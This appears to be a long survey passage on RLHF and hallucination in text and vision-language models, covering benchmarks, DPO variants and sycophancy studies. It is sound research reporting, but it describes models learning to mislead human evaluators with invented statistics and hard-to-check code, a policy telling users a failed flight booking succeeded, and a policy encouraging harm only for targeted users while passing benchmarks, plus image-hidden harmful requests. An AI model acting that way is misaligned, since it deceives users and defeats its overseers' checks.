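A rubric can reward a policy for including important facts. For a question about American presidential elections, a developer could require the number of electors and the number of votes needed to win, then give the full reward only if the answer includes both and passes the truth check. An empty answer would no longer get the same reward as a correct one. The developer would also have to choose a reward for abstaining. If the reward were 1 for a complete and correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for anything else, guessing would have a higher expected reward than abstaining when the policy's confidence was above 50%.

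Token-level credit addresses a different weakness, which is that GRPO spreads the penalty for one false claim over the whole answer. A claim checker such as VeriScore identifies which claims failed, so a program could in principle penalise only the tokens that express them. The policy would then learn something even when every answer in the group contained an error. However, the program would have to match each claim to the right words, and a reward confined to single claims would not keep the whole answer relevant.

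*Features as Rewards* (2026) derives the reward from a model's features, the term interpretability researchers use for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. The policy learns to produce fewer hallucinations and to correct or retract the ones it does produce.

The researchers compared this with supervised fine-tuning. Training on examples of corrections raised the share of hallucinations the policy fixed by only about 2 to 4%, a gain that reinforcement learning achieved fairly easily. They then added examples of retractions. In one setting, the resulting model did 8 percentage points better than the starting model but more than 15 points worse than the reinforcement-learning policy. In another, which also counted how readily the policy hallucinated in the first place, it achieved less than a third of the reduction that reinforcement learning did.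 The researchers didn't fully evaluate the supervised model, so these gaps are approximate.

### Online and offline training compared

In the Qwen3 experiments, offline DPO and one of the online runs both used VeriScore. After online training, 40.6% of claims in long answers were wrong, compared with 53.4% after DPO. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute DPO's small gain to its fixed data. Even the better answer in a pair usually contained errors, and the pairs didn't change as the policy improved. But the online policy lost far more on AlpacaEval, so it wasn't better overall until the researchers changed the reward.

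Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found almost no difference in precision between offline DPO (67.8%) and their main online model (68.1%). The online model was much better on overall quality, with a win rate of 54.4% compared with 37.8% for DPO, but its reward included relevance, while the researchers had chosen the DPO pairs for precision alone.

The online run with only the precision reward is a fairer comparison with DPO. It reached 69.7% precision and a 43.5% win rate, beating DPO by about 2 points on precision and 6 on win rate. Most of the apparent advantage of online training in the main comparison therefore came from the better reward. But an online loop makes such rewards easier to use, because developers can see how the policy exploits one version and add a term to stop it.

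The results of the two studies favour online training for reducing hallucinations in text, but differ on how much it helps. Both studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and neither collected new human labels.

### When training increases hallucinations

Reinforcement learning that doesn't target factuality can make a model less factual. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Evidence supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims and 55.0% of those from DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The figures were 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for its counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect the reasoning models' training concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected facts.

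*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. Reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4 families trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning became more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. Models with only one of the two stages became less factual. The paper's hypothesis for the models with only reinforcement learning is that such training is naturally unstable.

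Both findings can be true of DeepSeek-R1. Recalling a single fact is a different task from writing several paragraphs without a mistake. Accuracy also counts only right answers, so a model that starts guessing on questions it used to skip can score higher on accuracy while giving more wrong answers.

Supervised fine-tuning can itself cause hallucinations. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that it led models to wrongly copy details from the training examples, sometimes on questions that the pretrained model could have answered. Demonstrations can also contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. If a labeller gives the correct birthday of an obscure poet, for example, the model mostly learns to answer such questions with a date.

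Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning on the model's own most accurate answers, but the gains vary. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, this fine-tuning raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. It made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B.

The absence of unfamiliar facts may also help explain why supervised fine-tuning worked so well on InstructGPT's summaries and similar tasks. The labellers' answers were supposed to contain only information from the prompt, so the model could learn to imitate them without inventing anything.

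## Using the loop on models that read images

When a vision-language model (VLM) misdescribes a picture, a labeller can see the mistake without looking anything up, so human comparisons should work better against these mistakes than against invented facts. The first large attempt to use such comparisons improved answers overall, but about as many answers still contained hallucinations. Later methods reduced hallucinations much more, mostly by changing what the feedback covers and who writes the training answers.

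### From picture to words

Most VLMs join three parts. An image encoder, often based on OpenAI's CLIP, turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, which can be as simple as one linear layer, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then reads them together with the user's question and writes an answer one token at a time. The only formal change to RLHF is that the prompt x now includes an image.

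The language model in a VLM has usually been trained on far more text than images. LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023 whose later versions appear in most of the experiments below, learnt to discuss images from about 150,000 conversations. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that text-only models had instruction collections of more than 100 million examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's conversations from captions and object positions, so some of them described things that weren't in the images.

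A vision-language model (VLM) has learned very well which words go together, and its evidence about the picture is often too weak to override that. Suppose that, judging by text alone, the odds are 9 to 1 that a description of a busy street will mention pedestrians. The street in the picture has none, but the visual evidence favours "no pedestrians" by only 3 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour of mentioning pedestrians, so the description will mention them 75% of the time. If the visual evidence were 30 to 1 against pedestrians, that would fall to 23%. A VLM doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its errors follow the same pattern.

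In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by checking how often models invented objects typical of a scene. For ten common living-room objects, LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% on pictures of living rooms. Across four types of scene, the rate rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points when the object suited the scene. Even GPT-4V, OpenAI's best VLM at the time, showed a rise of 5.0 points.

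VLMs hallucinate objects much more often in longer descriptions. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the VLM InstructBLIP was asked for a short caption, 2.4% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 27.0% when it was asked for a detailed description. A short caption can stop at the obvious objects, such as a dog on a sofa, while a long one has to cover less clear parts of the picture, where it is easiest for the model to guess based on what such scenes usually contain.

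### Counting invented objects

The usual measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It compares the objects in a description with a list of the objects in the picture, and it comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{descriptions with an invented object}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

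Suppose a photo shows a dog, a sofa, a clock and a television, and a VLM writes, "A dog lies on a sofa in front of a television while a person reaches for a remote." The description mentions five objects, and two of them, the person and the remote, aren't in the photo, so CHAIR_i is 2/5, or 40%. If the model describes nine other photos without inventing any objects, CHAIR_s over the ten descriptions is 10%.

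The missing clock affects neither number. Coverage (or recall) separately measures the share of real objects that the description mentions, which here is 3/4, or 75%.

The list of objects usually comes from COCO, a photo collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. With this list, CHAIR doesn't count an invented chandelier, because COCO has no label for chandeliers. It doesn't count wrong colours either. A description that calls a red pedestrian light green can get a perfect CHAIR score, even though the mistake could endanger a blind user waiting to cross.

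Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of 300 COCO photos. Papers often call its two results the response-level rate (CHAIR_s) and the mention-level rate (CHAIR_i). AMBER, a newer benchmark, does something similar with 1,004 images and also reports coverage.

POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a dog in the image, and half of the objects in the questions are absent. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside what is in the picture. This format exposes models that answer yes to everything. In one set of results that Sun and colleagues cite, the original LLaVA answered yes to 98.8% of the questions in the easiest version and got 50.4% right, which is close to chance. But a model's yes-or-no answers can contradict its longer descriptions, so a good POPE score doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions.

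Sun and colleagues therefore built MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open questions on topics such as counts, positions and objects that aren't in the picture. One asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when the bread has no jam. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of what the picture contains, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination. GPT-4's judgments matched people's 94% of the time on answers from two models. Yu, Yao and colleagues nevertheless found this written information too incomplete for GPT-4 to catch hallucinations reliably, and had people judge the answers instead.

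MMHal-Bench has two further weaknesses. Its developers warn that short or evasive answers can score well. It also has only 96 questions, so a hallucination rate of 60% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### A reward model with the captions in front of it

Sun and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF as the first VLM trained with RLHF. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. Their crowdworkers had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only to break ties, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had put helpfulness first.

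In early runs, the reward model often failed to detect hallucinations. It had started as a copy of the supervised VLM, so it probably made errors on many of the same images. The team considered collecting new comparisons, as Anthropic and Meta had done, but thought this too expensive and doubted that more labels would make the reward model much better at judging images.

Instead, they showed the reward model facts that the policy didn't get. For most photos, these were five captions that people had written. If the policy describes a man with an umbrella and none of the captions mentions one, the reward model has a reason to lower the score even if it can't make out the man's hands. The team also penalised long answers and, where the dataset included a correct answer, wrong choices. They then ran PPO on about 72,000 prompts. The results for the 7-billion-parameter policy were:

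| Training | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| PPO, reward model with captions and facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy earned more reward by writing longer answers, and its score for avoiding hallucinations didn't change. The extra facts raised that score, but the share of answers with a hallucination was 67% before the full training and 68% after it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it went from 55% to 57%. These differences amount to one or two questions, which suggests that the average answer improved while hallucinations stayed about as common.

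One of the team's examples suggests why. The prompt is a photo with a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas" and a question about where the photo was taken. The supervised model answers that it is the Houston airport. The RLHF model answers that it is George Bush Intercontinental Airport and says that the sign gives the airport's name. That may be the right airport, but Houston has two large airports, and the quoted text of the sign doesn't name either one.

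### Correcting the words that are wrong

Long descriptions are hard to compare, and the comparisons carry little information. If one description misreads a clock and the other invents a bystander, labellers may disagree about which is better, and the training data won't contain the correct time whichever they choose.

For RLHF-V, people instead rewrote the wrong parts of a model's answers and left the rest alone. Yu, Yao and colleagues collected about 1,400 corrected answers, with an average of 2.65 corrections in 64 words. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Each original and its corrected version formed a pair for a variant of DPO that gives the corrected words extra weight:

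$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p_k + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p_k\Big]$$

Here p_k is the probability of token k, γ is the extra weight, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. The team set γ to 5. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 8 corrected ones, this raises the corrections' share of the weight from 12% to 40%.

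RLHF-V trains offline, despite its name. The base model, a 13-billion-parameter VLM called Muffin, generated its answers once, and neither the answers nor the corrections changed during training. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. When people checked 146 answers for every kind of hallucination, the rate fell less, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of this drop came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an older set of human-written answers to short questions about images, which had already cut the rate to 65.1%. The extra weight on corrected words may not have mattered, since ordinary DPO reached 57.5%, a difference well within the margin of error for 146 answers.

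The corrections seem to be much more informative than comparisons. After training on only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as rarely as it did after training on roughly 2,000 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons.

Detailed labels can also train a reward model. For *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023), ten annotators marked the accurate and inaccurate parts of 16,000 image descriptions by InstructBLIP. A version of DPO used these labels to raise the probability of accurate passages and lower that of inaccurate ones, which reduced hallucinations by 41% in human ratings. The labels were also used to train a reward model, which picked the best of 64 descriptions generated by the unchanged policy. This reduced hallucinations by 55% but took 64 times as much computation as generating one description.

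The researchers ran no reinforcement learning, but they found a loophole that it would probably have exploited. A reward model that only separated accurate from inaccurate text gave very high scores to vague commentary that is hard to get wrong, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. The researchers gave commentary its own label and used that version of the reward model. It also worked on descriptions by other VLMs, though unevenly. Choosing the best of 16 descriptions reduced hallucinations by 57% for mPLUG-Owl and 15% for LLaVA.

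RLAIF-V (2024) replaced human annotators with a model and came closer to the online loop. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, another open model judged which contained fewer hallucinations, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. The developers then repeated the process with answers from the updated policy. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) retested the 7-billion-parameter version in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. Its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 16.0%, compared with 55.7% for LLaVA-1.5, the model it started from. Coverage on AMBER fell only from 51.6% to 50.4%.

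Comparisons like this are reliable only within one paper. Two later papers report this rate for RLAIF-V as 14.7% and 8.6%, a larger difference than separates many competing methods.

### Whether the policy has to write the answers itself

Yang and colleagues think RLAIF-V did so well because the policy had written both answers in every pair. In their view, methods that train on corrected answers waste much of their data because the starting model would almost never have written those answers.

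Their argument follows from the KL penalty, which keeps an answer's probability at 0 if its reference probability is 0. DPO can also fail when the reference probability is very small but above 0. Suppose a corrected answer has a reference probability of 10^−40, η is 0.1, and training raises the answer's log-probability by 50 without changing the original answer's. DPO then treats the pair as learnt, giving it less than 1% of the maximum weight in further updates. But the corrected answer's probability is still only about 5 × 10^−19, so the policy will effectively never write it.

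The claim that such answers can "never" be learnt is too strong, because language models don't give any token a probability of exactly 0. Every long answer is also improbable. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the policy writes a particular 100-token description about once in 10^30 attempts, even if that description is typical of its output. It is more useful to check whether the corrected answer contains words to which the policy gives a much lower probability than it gives its own. PPO doesn't solve the problem either. It avoids wasting updates on answers the policy wouldn't write, but it therefore can't learn from them.

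The remedy in the paper, OPA-DPO, is to make the corrected answers likely before DPO starts. The policy answers 4,800 prompts, GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the policy both the corrected answers and reference answers from the dataset. This fine-tuned model then becomes the reference model for DPO. The experiments include each step on its own:

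| Training | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination, 7B | Same, 13B | Coverage, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 34.7% | 31.8% | 51.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% | 52.8% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% | 48.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 12.8% | 47.9% |

Each step helps by itself, so we would expect some improvement from doing both. If their effects multiplied, the rates would be about 15% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. The actual rates are lower, which suggests that the fine-tuning made DPO more effective.

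But this experiment did not test fresh sampling, because both DPO runs used the same stored answers and corrections, and the policy generated nothing new during training. In the paper's subtitle, "on-policy data" means answers to which the starting model gives a reasonable probability, regardless of who wrote them.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, came closer to testing the source of the answers. They first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs whose winner was a reference answer from the dataset. For the next round, the updated policy wrote five answers to each prompt. A classifier with access to the reference answer judged whether each one contained a hallucination, and the researchers paired the cleanest answer with the worst. They dropped prompts where all five answers were clean or all five hallucinated. Then they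 varied the second round:

| Pairs in the second round | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round only) | 48.7% | 50% |
| Policy's own answers, filtered | 13.7% | 34% |
| Same, but a reference answer as the winner | 24.3% | 48% |
| Policy's own answers, unfiltered | 19.0% | 65% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the clearest evidence that the winning answers should come from the policy. Reference answers should be at least as accurate as the policy's, yet training on them was much less effective. They may also differ in length and style, so the experiment can't establish that their low probability under the policy was the only reason.

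Another explanation in the paper is that training on an unfamiliar answer leaves the model's most likely mistake in place. For example, given an image of two dogs, a policy might assign "three" a probability of 0.6, "two" 0.3 and "a pair of" almost zero. If the training answer is "a pair of dogs", that phrase becomes slightly more likely, but "three" stays ahead of "two". If the feedback instead ranks the policy's own answer "two dogs" above its own answer "three dogs", training acts directly on the choice between "two" and "three", which the policy gets wrong.

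The last row gives the results without the filter. There were nearly twice as many pairs, but in some of them even the preferred response contained a hallucination. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose to 65%, so on-policy sampling with bad labels did worse there than the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had a rate of 61%.

*RLHF-V*'s corrections have reliable labels, but their wording is unfamiliar to the policy. Using the policy's own answers avoids this problem, but they may all contain the same mistake. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) try to get reliable labels and familiar wording by giving the policy hints. The policy captions a photo several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A larger VLM compares these pictures with the photo and lists the objects that keep recurring. The policy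 writes new descriptions using this list as a hint, and the larger VLM picks the best and worst. DPO then trains the policy on these two descriptions with the hint removed.

In the paper's tests on Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses containing hallucinations fell from 51.3% to 4.0%. The model also improved on general vision tests, with its MMVP score rising from 23.3% to 30.6%, so it hadn't merely learnt to say less. However, some of the gain may have come from the 72-billion-parameter judge's better reading of the photos rather than from the synthetic pictures.

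These experiments support training a VLM on answers it could plausibly have written, provided that the labels are good. None of them tests fresh human labels, because people labelled answers for LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V only once, and models judge the answers in the newer work.

### Using the measure as the reward

CHAIR needs no human judge once the objects in a picture are known, so it can serve directly as a verifier reward. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues did this with PPO on InstructBLIP. To save memory, they froze the whole model and trained only 20 vectors that precede the user's instruction, along with a small value model. They compared two rewards:

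| Reward | Mentioned objects that were real | Coverage | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIR_i | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Balanced score | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With CHAIR alone, the policy learnt to mention hardly anything. A developer who looked only at the last column would have picked this version as the best. The balanced score combines precision P, the share of mentioned objects that are real, with coverage R:

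$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the earlier example, the description with the imaginary person and remote has a precision of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.75, for a score of 0.67. "A dog" has perfect precision but a coverage of only 0.25, for a score of 0.40, although CHAIR would have ranked it above the other description.

The balanced reward kept coverage almost unchanged, but descriptions shrank from an average of 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the loss of redundant or invented details. The coverage figure supports their explanation for objects on the COCO list, but not for colours, actions or anything else the list omits. The reward and the test used the same kind of count, so a policy that started inventing colours would have scored just as well. The results come from a single training run.

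Photos outside research collections don't come with lists of the objects in them. When an automatic object detector supplied the lists for training, 22.3% of descriptions contained an invented object, which is higher than the 17.8% with human annotations but still far below the starting rate.

Other methods can also lower hallucination rates by making models more reticent. OPA-DPO's coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models avoid uncertain details and say "yes" less often on POPE. This matters for claims that a small model has overtaken a large one. Yu, Xu and colleagues say that their 13-billion-parameter model surpasses GPT-4V. It hallucinated in 12.8% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4V, but it mentioned only 47.9% of the objects in the pictures, while GPT-4V mentioned 67.1%. Its lead on MMHal-Bench was about three questions.

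### Harmful requests in pictures

People can also use pictures to hide a harmful request. A user might upload a photo of a bottle of antifreeze and ask how much of this to put in a colleague's coffee. Neither the photo nor the question is harmful on its own. A user can also type the whole request into an image and ask the model to follow the instructions in it. A policy that learnt to refuse from text prompts may miss both kinds of request, because the dangerous words never appear in the text prompt.

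Whether a refusal is false also depends on both the picture and the text. For example, a model should answer "How do I sharpen this?" when the photo shows a kitchen knife. Labellers, reward models and any safety classifier therefore have to evaluate the picture and text together, and the training prompts need to include harmless image-text pairs that resemble harmful ones.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) adapts Safe RLHF to prompts with images. Its dataset records preferences for helpfulness and safety separately and grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. The paper reports that training improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. Improving both is encouraging because they often conflict, but these relative figures don't show how many harmful answers remain.

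Research on VLMs has focused more on hallucination. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) lists five studies that used reinforcement learning. None targeted harmful responses, and only LLaVA-RLHF used a reward model trained on human preferences. There is therefore much less evidence that the loop reduces harm in VLMs than in text models.

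### Newer models and what remains hard

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models start with a lower hallucination rate. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) reports CHAIR scores on AMBER of 7.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model. A method that gives a large relative improvement on the older model may have less room to improve the newer one.

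Sarker and colleagues halved Qwen3-VL's hallucination rate to 2.9% without reinforcement learning. They found that small changes to an image, such as hiding parts of it, could greatly shift a VLM's internal representation, and that hallucinations increased with these shifts. Their method masks each training image in 100 different ways and trains the connector to give the full image a representation close to the average for the masked versions. It then trains the model to match images with accurate text. On LLaVA-1.6, the method beat DPO on 10 of 11 measures with the same training data.

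That result suggests that part of the problem is how the model represents the picture, which feedback on finished answers can change only indirectly. The training still used human feedback, because its text came from 2,000 of the examples people had corrected for RLHF-V.

The strongest models still have trouble with images. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. This may be partly because reasoning can't recover a detail that the image encoder failed to pass on.

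## When people approve of wrong or flattering answers

Collecting new human labels in each round can correct a reward model's mistakes, but not a fault that people like. Suppose a user says that old church windows are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows. In fact, the panes are uneven because medieval glassmakers produced them that way. If most labellers believe the same story as the user, they will prefer a policy that agrees with the user in every round.

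Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the score used in training, the approval of human evaluators and the true quality of the answer. The total error in the score is then

$$r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{true}} = (r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{human}}) + (r_{\text{human}} - r_{\text{true}})$$

New labels shrink the first bracket. They leave the second one alone, and it grows if the policy finds answers that mislead more people.

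### Flattery in the comparisons

Sycophancy is seeking someone's approval at the expense of a good answer, for example by repeating a user's mistake or praising a weak poem because the user wrote it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really not sure. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants also repeated the mistake in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

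To test whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. People tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs, and this agreement was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

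The next test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also favoured explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, and a user whose own belief is at stake may be less impartial.

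### How training amplifies a mild bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens to such a bias during training. Suppose the reference model agrees with the claim about church windows 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If 62% of labellers prefer agreement, the Bradley–Terry formula gives agreeing answers a score about 0.5 higher. The ideal solution of the training objective then depends on the strength of the KL penalty:

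| KL coefficient, η | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

A 62–38 split among labellers can therefore produce a policy that nearly always agrees. In general, if p is the reference model's probability of agreeing, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

where each m is the average of exp(r/η) over answers of that kind, and Z is the average over all answers. With η = 1, this gives the 9-point rise in the table. The factor p(1 − p) is close to 0 when the reference model almost never agrees with a falsehood, so training has little to amplify there. The exponential also gives great weight to the highest scores. With a weak KL penalty, a few very persuasive false answers can outweigh many mediocre ones, even if corrections score better on average.

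In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found such reward gaps on a sizeable share of prompts, and the gaps predicted which way the policy's behaviour drifted. Real training runs do not reach the ideal solution, so the table shows only the direction of the drift.

### Whether human feedback is the source

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage. They reasoned that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it.

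Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, make a stronger case against the usual explanation. They tested three open models after every stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations, by an average of 4.2 points. In all nine, the model with only supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training. One benchmark describes a user's background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two positions. These are the rates at which each model sided with the user:

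| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The largest late increase was in OLMo 3. It came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards that did not depend on anyone's approval.

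These results are good evidence that sycophancy can arise without RLHF. They are weaker evidence about online RLHF, because the preference stage in all three models used DPO or a related method, with no reward model for the policy to exploit during training. The demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning may also indirectly reflect human preferences if an earlier chat model wrote them.

Different kinds of sycophancy may have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how strongly a model favours its answer from how far a user's claim shifts that preference. A model might favour the right answer by 2 on a logarithmic scale, making it about 7 times as probable as the wrong one. A user's claim that shifts the balance by 1.5 toward the wrong answer won't change the model's answer, but it would if the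 lead were only 1. Counting changed answers doesn't separate the size of the lead from the size of the shift, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models and found that even those that were only pretrained deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. When a user objected without giving a reason, the pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every model with further training dropped correct answers more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as doubtful ones, which looks more like compliance than a reasonable response to new evidence. This tendency to give in to objections comes from training after pretraining, though the experiment doesn't show that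 human comparisons in particular cause it.

### Evaluators who became worse at judging

People can also approve of a wrong answer that doesn't flatter them. Wen and colleagues trained small models with PPO, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and they could see the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements.

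The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learnt from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated how the students checked programs in a pilot study.

| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
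|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. In the first, evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time. New labels from these evaluators would have taught a reward model to favour many of the wrong answers.

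The trained reading model invented plausible statistics, picked out convenient passages and kept its arguments consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which was easy to catch. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on testing it. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

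The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. However, the time limits were tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so the evaluators had to depend on the model's argument. People with much more time would presumably do better, but labellers on commercial projects don't usually have it either.

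### Training on users' ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are free and plentiful, and they come from people who know what they wanted, but a model might flatter those same people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen when a model is trained on such ratings, using language models to play the users. In every round, the simulated users rated conversations with the newest policy, so the feedback was always on its current behavior.

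The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learnt to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, modelled on therapy, it learnt to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded support. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

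Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The policy learnt to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model. A benchmark can easily miss harm confined to so few conversations, especially if its prompts contain none of the clues.

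The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers instructed them to, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It does show that a policy may need little such feedback to learn to give bad advice. Paid labellers are a safer source of feedback in one respect, because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer and so can exploit only weaknesses that many labellers share.

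### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

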